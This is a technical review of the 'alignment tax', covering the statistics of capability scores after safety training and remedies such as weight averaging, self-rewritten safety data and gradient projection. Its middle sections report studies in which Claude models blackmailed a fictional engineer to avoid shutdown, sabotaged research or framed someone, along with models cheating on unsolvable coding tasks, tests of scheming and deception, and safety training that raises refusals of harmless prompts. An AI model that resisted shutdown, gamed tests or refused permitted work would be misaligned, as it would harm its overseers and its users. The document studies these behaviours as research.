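Jagadeesh and colleagues accurately conclude that there is "no evidence of capability degradation". Their data support the stronger claim that the training preserved ability in science, mathematics and coding, but not in instruction following, where a loss of 3.5 points would still fit the results. With the more lenient 1.645 in the formula, the lower end of the interval is −2.7, so the model narrowly passes with a 3-point margin but would still fail with a 2-point margin. The control scored only 16.4% on the instruction-following test, so a 3-point loss would be nearly a fifth of its score.

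The team almost certainly asked each GPQA Diamond question several times, because the published interval is too narrow for a single attempt per question. If each model had answered the 198 questions once and the team had compared the totals without pairing, the interval would have run from about −4 to +13 points. Pairing alone could not have narrowed it enough. A net gain of about nine questions requires at least nine answers to change, which keeps the standard error at 1.5 points or more, and the published interval implies 1.25. Also, neither score corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 198.

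The paper does not report how the team used the repeated answers. If the team averaged them for each question before computing the interval, the interval is sound. If it counted every answer as a separate question, the interval is too narrow. With 12 or 13 passes, this second method would produce almost exactly this width.

The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because the paper reports no repeat runs of either arm. The gain on GPQA Diamond would still be significant if runs varied by 1.0 point, as they did for the small Gemma model discussed earlier (z = 2.5), but not if they varied by 4.4 points, as they did for the models trained to reason in Greek (z = 0.7). The rise on SWE-Bench Pro makes a real general gain more plausible, although both results come from the same pair of models.

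Nobody knows what caused the gain in science. The training conversations cover scientific research, mathematics and engineering, so GPQA Diamond is not strictly held out. The training also rewarded models for stating their assumptions and correcting themselves, which might help with hard problems generally. The aligned run may also have scored higher by chance.

The paper gives no GPQA Diamond score for the helpfulness control described earlier, which used the same conversations but a different reward. A score of about 76% would make the conversations the likely cause of the gain, while a score near 71.5% would make the reward for beneficial behaviour the more likely cause.

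### Other explanations for the alignment gains

On ten representative tests of alignment and health, the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved significantly on seven and the helpfulness control on none.

This suggests that the reward was the cause, but it doesn't rule out a general gain. The beneficial reward could have made the model more capable, which could then have raised its alignment scores. Showing that the helpfulness control gained just as much in science and coding would have been strong evidence against that explanation.

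Refusals are another possible explanation, because some tests reward caution for its own sake. R-Judge asks whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690 on its main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A model could therefore improve on such a test merely by becoming more suspicious.

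The beneficial-trait model refused 23.9% of the alignment questions, compared with 13.2% for the control. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that neither model refused. The beneficial-trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 11.0 points on average.

Seven of those 20 tests measure the traits the model was trained to have, and scores on them rose by about 20 points on average. Scores on the other 13 rose by about 6. Scores on a test of scheming and a test of deception in the chain of thought each changed by less than half a point. Refusals clearly don't explain the whole alignment gain, but when they are excluded, the evidence is weaker for deception than for the other behaviours.

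In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of conversations. That is only 12 more refusals per thousand conversations, but it nearly doubles the original rate. None of the four capability tests was designed to detect this increase.

The most useful evidence of a targeted gain comes from coding tasks that have no honest solution. Programming skill should not help much with these, because the right response is to admit failure rather than cheat. On the tasks neither model refused, the score rose from 14.5% to 36.4%. But in a separate evaluation of such tasks, the two models misbehaved about equally often (49.7% and 47.3%), so the size of this gain depends on how the team measured it.

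### Subtracting ability from alignment scores

A capability-residual analysis tries to remove the part of an alignment score that ability predicts. Regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points, gives the prediction:

residual = alignment score − (a + b · capability score)

The slope b is the number of alignment points that go with each extra point of capability, and a sets the height of the line. Here is an example with four models:

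| Model | GPQA | Honesty | Honesty predicted from GPQA | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 54 | 52.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 60 | 53 | 57.5 | −4.5 |
| C | 70 | 67 | 62.5 | +4.5 |
| D | 80 | 66 | 67.5 | −1.5 |

*Invented scores. The best-fitting line has a = 27.5 and b = 0.5.*

Models C and D have almost the same honesty score, but C scores higher than its ability predicts and D scores slightly lower. C is therefore the better model to study to find a method that improves honesty itself.

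Jagadeesh and colleagues applied this to 13 released OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and 33 alignment tests. They wanted to know whether the tests have anything in common besides capability. They measured capability by averaging each model's rescaled results on GPQA, HMMT and SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test.

Subtracting ability lowered the average correlation between two alignment tests from 0.107 to 0.063, a drop of about two fifths. Randomly shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03, so some shared tendency remained. The team also predicted each model's result on one alignment test from its results on the others. Subtracting ability lowered the correlation between prediction and result from 0.288 to 0.165, which was still above chance.

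This supports the idea that a model can have broad behavioural tendencies separate from its ability. It doesn't show that the beneficial-trait training produced a targeted gain, because the team analysed its released models, not the change this training caused.

The method can still give a rough estimate of how much of the gain was targeted. GPQA Diamond scores rose by 4.7 points and alignment test scores by 9.1 on average. If general ability explained the whole alignment gain, alignment scores would have to rise by almost 2 points for each point on GPQA. With the slope of 0.5 from the invented example, ability would explain only about 2.4 of the 9.1 points. The real slope is unknown, and GPQA may understate the gain in ability, since SWE-Bench Pro scores rose more. But a slope of almost 2 would be steep across 53 very different tests, so most of the gain was probably targeted.

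Thirteen models from one company are a weak basis for estimating such slopes. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was only 0.02 when they used 18 models.

shash42's objection also applies when all the models come from one company. If each generation of OpenAI models received both more capability training and more alignment training, the two would rise together, and subtracting ability would also remove some real alignment. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) shows this in a simulation where the adjustment lowered a score's correlation with the trait it was meant to measure from 0.973 to 0.748. When the trait and the unwanted factor are perfectly correlated, no calculation can separate them. The adjustment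 can also remove too little, because a capability score that omits some ability, such as planning over long tasks, will leave that ability's effects in the residual.

Comparing models with similar changes in ability avoids much of this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes such a comparison, used to answer the reverse question of whether models that misbehave after fine-tuning are merely damaged. Across all the models, those that lost more ability tended to misbehave slightly more, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.27. But the controls described earlier, trained on the same prompts with different answers, had similar changes in ability and almost no shift in behaviour, so lost ability could not be the main cause of the misbehaviour.

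If a model's alignment and science scores have both risen, its developer can train the control model for longer, until it matches the aligned model on GPQA Diamond and a coding test. Any remaining difference in alignment between the two is unlikely to come from the abilities those tests measure.

### When the gain is too narrow

An alignment gain can be independent of ability and still be worth little, because the model may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The team found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three such tests, which gave it opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone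 for a crime.

To reduce misbehaviour, the team generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the model's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on data this similar to the tests almost solved the problem on all three. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures, in which an automated auditor looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic had used this kind of data, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations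 far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice rather than resisting temptation itself, worked better. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. The model trained on advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall in a broader automated assessment.

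The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. As in OpenAI's helpfulness control, training on the right kind of conversation achieved little if the answers didn't contain the right lesson.

The post reports no general capability tests, so it can't show whether either dataset caused an alignment tax. It does show why alignment tests, like capability tests, should differ from the training data. OpenAI's health-only model is stronger evidence of a broad gain, because its training conversations had little in common with tests of cheating at coding.

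### Reading the two changes together

A loss of ability can raise a model's alignment score. AgentHarm tests agents on harmful tasks and gives a high safety score to a model that tries and fails. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. The safety score doesn't show whether the model refused the tasks or was unable to complete them.

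The table applies when the developer has compared the aligned model with a suitable control and has enough data to tell the four cases apart.

| Alignment | Capability | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | A general gain, possibly with a targeted gain as well | Whether the model still behaves better than a control of equal ability |
| Rises | Stays within the margin | A targeted gain, which may be narrow | Alignment tests that look nothing like the training data |
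| Rises | Falls | An alignment tax, or a model too weak to complete harmful tasks | Whether the model refuses harmful tasks or attempts them and fails |
| Does not rise | Rises | A general gain only | Whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect an improvement |

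## Finding the cause of a loss and reducing it

After confirming a loss of ability, a developer has to work out what to change. The loss could come from gaps in the safety data, a conflict between safety and ability, the wording of the examples, the amount of training, or a learned habit of thinking briefly. Several of these causes can act at once, and each can produce the same drop in score. To separate them, the developer changes one thing, repeats the training, and checks whether the loss shrinks while safety stays the same.

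### Five possible causes

**Forgetting** is a risk when the safety data contain little mathematics or code. Mixing ordinary tasks back into training, as PPO-ptx did with pretraining text, tests whether forgetting caused the loss. *SAVeR²* reports the reverse experiment, in which removing the reasoning tasks from a 7-billion-parameter model's safety training lowered its score from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

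**Conflicting gradients** are a more direct cause of loss. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve a score fastest. If the gradient for safety points partly against the gradient for mathematics, an update that follows the safety gradient makes the model worse at mathematics. A developer can compute both gradients on small batches of examples, then train only on the safety examples that conflict least.

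The closest published test concerns the opposite problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless data makes an aligned model unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested a model that initially complied with none of the harmful test requests. The model complied with 83% of them after training on 100 random harmless examples, and with 54% after training on the 100 least conflicting examples. Avoiding conflict therefore prevented only about a third of the increase. If the alignment tax behaves the same way, avoiding conflict will reduce it but not eliminate it.

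**Unfamiliar text** is common because another model usually writes the reasoning in safety datasets. Learning to imitate that reasoning may change how a model reasons about everything. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two models of similar size exchange safety data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of average reasoning accuracy after training on a DeepSeek model's answers, but only 0.5 points after training on its own. The DeepSeek model's weaker reasoning could explain some of the loss, but not all of it, because Qwen ended up about 11 points below the DeepSeek model's own score.

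Less familiar training text doesn't always do more harm, though. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, safety data it had generated itself had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Yet the model scored slightly higher on reasoning after training on STAR-1 (65.0%) than on its own data (64.4%). STAR-1's small size may have limited the damage.

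*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another problem with imitation, which adjusts the model towards every word of an example, including many unrelated to safety. The paper instead lets the model write its own answer and corrects mainly the words that determine whether it complies.

A developer can detect **too much training** by testing checkpoints along the way. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined.

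A model may need very little safety training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B on direct refusals from the Safety Tax study. Ten examples raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. In a separate experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples rose from 100 to 600. The paper doesn't report reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples, so it doesn't show whether such light training avoids the tax.

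The size of each update matters as well as the number of updates. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on their dataset and found an average reasoning loss of 3 points. Xie and colleagues trained another model of that size on the same dataset, with a learning rate five times as high, and found a loss of 17 points. The models and tests also differed, but a developer with a large loss should try a lower learning rate before anything more complicated.

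**Learned brevity** comes from training on refusals that contain little or no reasoning. To test for it, the developer can give both models the same reasoning budget, or strip the reasoning from the refusals and retrain. When Lee and colleagues stripped the reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning average fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model gave more harmful answers. The harmless examples kept their full reasoning, so a dataset of only short refusals could do more damage.

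### Averaging the weights

The simplest remedy needs no retraining. The developer keeps the weights from before alignment training, θ₀, and mixes them with the weights from afterwards, θ:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

An α of 0 gives the old model, and an α of 1 gives the aligned one. The developer tries several values in between and picks one that is safe enough.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and other methods. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the others. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three tests, even when the team used up to four times as much of that text as alignment data. That amount was still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

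They argue that the two models share many useful features in their lower layers, so averaging those layers combines the models' strengths instead of diluting them. A refined version uses a different α for each group of layers. The main experiments used a small model and predate GPQA, but the method is still a standard baseline for newer methods.

### Safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, a possible remedy is to have the model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. Xie and colleagues gave s1.1 each example's reasoning and answer, asked it to rephrase them, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the instructions. They then trained s1.1 on the remaining rewrites. R1-ACT in the table is another safety dataset, whose reasoning assesses how harmful each request is.

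| Model | Safety training | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 39.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Direct refusals | 25.8 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B | Direct refusals, rewritten | 37.9 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 24.7 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 60.1 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B | Direct refusals | 35.4 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
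| s1.1-32B | Direct refusals, rewritten | 47.0 | 60.1 | 93.9 |

*Scores in percent from Xie and colleagues. The reasoning averages cover four tests, which differ slightly between the two model sizes.*

Rewriting helped in every comparison. The R1-ACT rows are the most convincing evidence because rewriting doubled the reasoning average without changing safety. The larger model recovered 23 of the 49 GPQA questions it had lost, so its alignment tax was still large.

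Some of this loss and recovery may come from the test itself. The same team measured 19.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Wang, Tu and colleagues measured 65.2% for the same model. The team's set-up apparently marked many good answers wrong, and its cap of 5,000 tokens may have cut others off. Training on rewritten data would help a model keep its usual format, which could raise its score without preserving any more ability. The results may also vary a good deal between runs. Two of the team's experiments seem to include training on 600 original examples, and accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

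ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, has the model write its safety data from scratch:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt that tells the model the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. Leave harmless prompts as they are.
2. Let the model write its reasoning and answer.
3. Discard any answer that a separate safety classifier considers unsafe.
4. Train the model on the remaining answers, without the instruction.

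Without the instruction, the filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well, and safety didn't improve. The method therefore depends on the model already being able to recognise harm, and a model with no safety training may not be.

On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%, while GPQA rose from 52.3% to 53.8%. GPQA fell in five of the study's seven models, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The largest rise was 9 points, on Qwen3-8B, but all five rival methods, including direct refusals, also raised that model's score by at least 7 points. The original model's 50.7% was probably too low because of a problem with its test run, so the 9-point rise is not good evidence of a negative tax.

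### Removing the conflict from each update

Gradient projection removes the part of a safety update that would affect a chosen ability. If g is the safety gradient and c is the capability gradient, the corrected update is:

g − (g · c / c · c) × c

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, −5) and a capability gradient of (1, 1).

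1. Calculate g · c, which is 3 × 1 + (−5) × 1 = −2. The minus sign means that the two gradients conflict.
2. Divide by c · c, which is 2, to get −1. The component of the safety gradient along the capability gradient is therefore (−1, −1).
3. Subtract it, which gives (3, −5) − (−1, −1) = (4, −4).

The new direction is at right angles to the capability gradient, because 4 × 1 + (−4) × 1 = 0. With a step size of 0.01, the original update would lower capability by about 0.02. The projected update leaves capability unchanged to a first approximation and keeps 94% of the safety gain.

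That approximation holds only near the current weights, because capability isn't a linear function of the weights. Suppose both weights start at 0 and capability is w₁ + w₂ − w₁² − w₂², so its gradient there is (1, 1). One projected step, to (0.04, −0.04), lowers capability by 0.0032. Ten such steps reach (0.4, −0.4) and lower it by 0.32, a hundred times as much. Recalculating the capability gradient along the way reduces this loss.

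Projection also protects only the abilities that the developer samples. If translation was not sampled and its gradient is (−2, 1), the original step would reduce translation ability by 0.11, and the projected step would reduce it slightly more, by 0.12.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both limits in practice. Their method, OGPSA, calculates capability gradients from up to 200 examples of each kind and removes all those directions from each safety update. They applied it to preference training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored 3.3% before training, 1.6% after ordinary training and 3.4% with OGPSA. The OGPSA score fell to 1.9% when they protected only general helpfulness, and to 1.5%, no better than ordinary training, when they never recalculated the capability gradients.

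GPQA scores followed the same pattern in that experiment. They fell from 34.2% to 31.3% with ordinary training and were 34.5% with OGPSA, though changes this small could be chance. When the team put supervised fine-tuning before preference training, OGPSA made almost no difference to GPQA (31.3% against 31.0%). The Llama model in the study scored 22.9% before any safety training, so GPQA was of little use for measuring any loss in that model.

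*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applies the idea to the model's internal activity instead of its gradients. Its method, NSPO, runs 1,000 samples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and records the input to each layer. During reinforcement learning, it allows only weight changes that keep each layer's output on those inputs almost the same. In principle, even a large weight change could leave these outputs identical, but in practice almost no change does, so NSPO tolerates small differences. It doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs on other text will stay the same.

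NSPO reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score on SuperGPQA, a broader test than GPQA, stayed at 27.7%, and its math performance held steady. With NSPO, Llama 3 8B lost 0.7 points on SuperGPQA and 2.9 on a test of instruction following. The same reinforcement learning without projection made the models safe but less capable. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model protected capabilities but lost much of the safety gain.

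The developer can also protect general ability too much. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 texts, ability improved but safety got worse, because training could change the weights in fewer ways.

The paper describes its margins of error as standard deviations over three runs. But for the school maths test GSM8K, nearly all of them match the standard error of a single run on 1,319 questions, so they probably don't measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

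### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

*SAVeR²* combines several of these remedies. It first fine-tunes a reasoning model on 100 safety prompts so that the model learns to assess whether a request is harmful. It then selects moderately difficult tasks and uses reinforcement learning to train the model on safety and reasoning together. The model writes its own answers, so the training text stays close to its usual style.

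Four safety rewards check whether the reasoning assesses the request, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether a refusal includes useful advice. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them using notes written for each prompt. The mathematics and coding rewards are verifiable in a stricter sense, since a program can compare an answer with the key or run the code.

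Unlike OGPSA, *SAVeR²* projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, so it keeps any overlap that helps both. The paper proves that the remaining loss is at most an amount that depends on the square of each step's size, as in the two-weight example. The method also favours reasoning tasks that conflict least with safety, which preserves more of the safety update but leaves out the tasks that most need protection.

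For the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety average rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average over five general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The score on LiveCodeBench, one of the five, fell much more, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The general average rose slightly for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The paper has no GPQA results.

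Projection made little measurable difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, but the difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.4, treating the scores as independent). The training also included mathematics and code, which could have hidden a loss from the safety training. A control trained on the reasoning tasks alone would show how much the safety training reduced the model's ability.

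### A geometric account of the tax

Projection works well only if safety and ability depend on largely separate directions inside the model. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical theory. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The theory assumes that becoming safer means moving that point in one direction and improving at a task means moving it in another. The task directions together span the capability subspace.

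The tax rate τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that subspace, when the safety direction has length 1. For a single ability, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions:

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain available without changing the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0° | 1 | 0% |

*Calculated from Young's formulas. The last column is the square root of 1 − τ.*

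At a tax rate of 0.25, a developer who insists on no change in ability can therefore still get 87% of the safety gain that the same amount of movement would allow without that constraint. The rate doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability.

The rate is a squared cosine, so it measures how strongly safety and ability are linked but not whether ability rises or falls as safety increases. It is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but moving towards safety raises the ability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. The paper describes 0° as the worst case, although under its formula safety and ability rise together at that angle. To predict a loss, a developer needs the sign of the cosine as well as the rate.

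The theory makes several predictions that experiments could test:

- Measuring the angles before alignment training should reveal which tasks will suffer most.
- For tasks that overlap with safety only because the model has limited room, the tax should shrink as models get wider. Young expects this for arithmetic and translation. With 100 unrelated abilities and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a tax rate of about 0.024.
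- For tasks that share real content with safety, the tax should level off above zero. Young's examples are persuasive writing and chemistry, because the same knowledge can serve harmless and harmful purposes.
- Using a different averaging ratio for each layer should help most when the angles vary a lot between layers.

Young tested none of these predictions. He shows that the theory fits earlier results, including those for weight averaging and NSPO, but says this is not evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies models that become less safe after training on harmless reasoning, and reports that their reasoning and safety directions are linked. This gives some indirect support to the idea of overlap, but not to the predicted sizes.

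A direct test would take fairly few resources. A researcher could measure the angles for a dozen tasks in an open model, publish the predicted order of losses, and then run the safety training. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions could be one of the tasks, though a larger chemistry test would give a more precise result.

### Comparing remedies at equal safety

A method that trains a model less will usually reduce its capabilities less, whatever its other merits. In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, light training on the original direct refusals left GPQA at 43.4%, above the untrained model's 39.9%. But the safety average stayed at 38.3%, so the training avoided a loss on GPQA without improving safety.

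Three teams trained the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on STAR-1. In the table, the safety score is the share of harmful StrongReject prompts that the model handled safely.

| Who ran the test | Safety | GPQA | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The STAR-1 team | 36.1 → 99.0 | 46.0 → 41.4 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| The SAVeR² team | 52.1 → 99.0 | – | 65.5 → 61.5 |
| The ThinkSafe team | 36.4 → 52.1 | 46.7 → 46.0 | 69.2 → 68.2 |

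*Scores in percent before and after training, from Wang, Tu and colleagues, SAVeR² and Lee and colleagues. Each team averaged a different set of reasoning tests.*

STAR-1 appears to cause almost no capability loss in the last row, but it also made the model only slightly safer. The ThinkSafe paper used LoRA for every method, which probably weakened the training. Its own method reached only 58.2% safety on this model, with a reasoning average of 69.6%. That is better than STAR-1's result under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how much capability the model would lose if ThinkSafe brought it to 99% safety.

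To compare methods fairly, a developer can plot safety on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis, then draw a straight line from the original model to the one with ordinary safety training. Any point on that line is available without a new method, because the developer could send a random share of requests to the old model and the rest to the new one. A remedy is useful only if it lands above the line. The results of Sun and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are suitable for this:

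| Method | Safety (StrongReject) | Instruction following (IFEval) | IFEval on the line at that safety | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| Weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 31.1 |
| Adding general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 28.5 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | – | 21.0 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | – | 31.3 |

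*Scores in percent after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The line's values are calculated from the first two rows. LoRA and OGPSA were safer than ordinary training, so they lie beyond its end.*

Adding general data seems to recover 5 points on IFEval, but the result is slightly below the line, so it did no better than mixing the two models' answers. Weight averaging is 3 points above the line, which could be chance. OGPSA's result is much stronger, at 12 points better than ordinary training with slightly higher safety. None of the methods clearly helped on GPQA, where the original loss was only about 3 points.

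LoRA caused the largest loss here. On the Llama model, it lowered GPQA to 10.3%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still guess, so this one must often have refused or given unreadable answers.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless XSTest prompts before it was trained on 1,000 direct refusals, but only half of them afterward. A fair comparison therefore requires equal rates of harmful answers and equal rates of refusals on harmless prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend measuring safety and usefulness together, because studies of the alignment tax often measure different parts of the trade-off.

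Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from the people who invented them. They usually tested open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, often with only about a thousand safety examples, and most trained each model only once. The *STAR-1* results show that a single run is weak evidence. After the same safety training, the number of GPQA Diamond questions that five models answered correctly changed by +9, −9, −6, −11 and +10, so testing only one of them could have suggested either a tax or a gain.

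A developer choosing a remedy can start with the cheapest:

1. Set a safety target and a limit on refusals of harmless prompts.
2. Repeat the ordinary training with fewer examples and a lower learning rate, and save checkpoints throughout.
3. Try several averages of the weights before and after training.
4. If the loss is still too large, let the model rewrite or generate its safety data, and keep the reasoning in the refusals.
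5. Try projection if the safety and capability gradients conflict. Test abilities that were not in the protected sample.
6. For each method, choose the version with the highest ability that meets both limits. Then retrain it with several seeds and compare the methods on questions that played no part in the choice.
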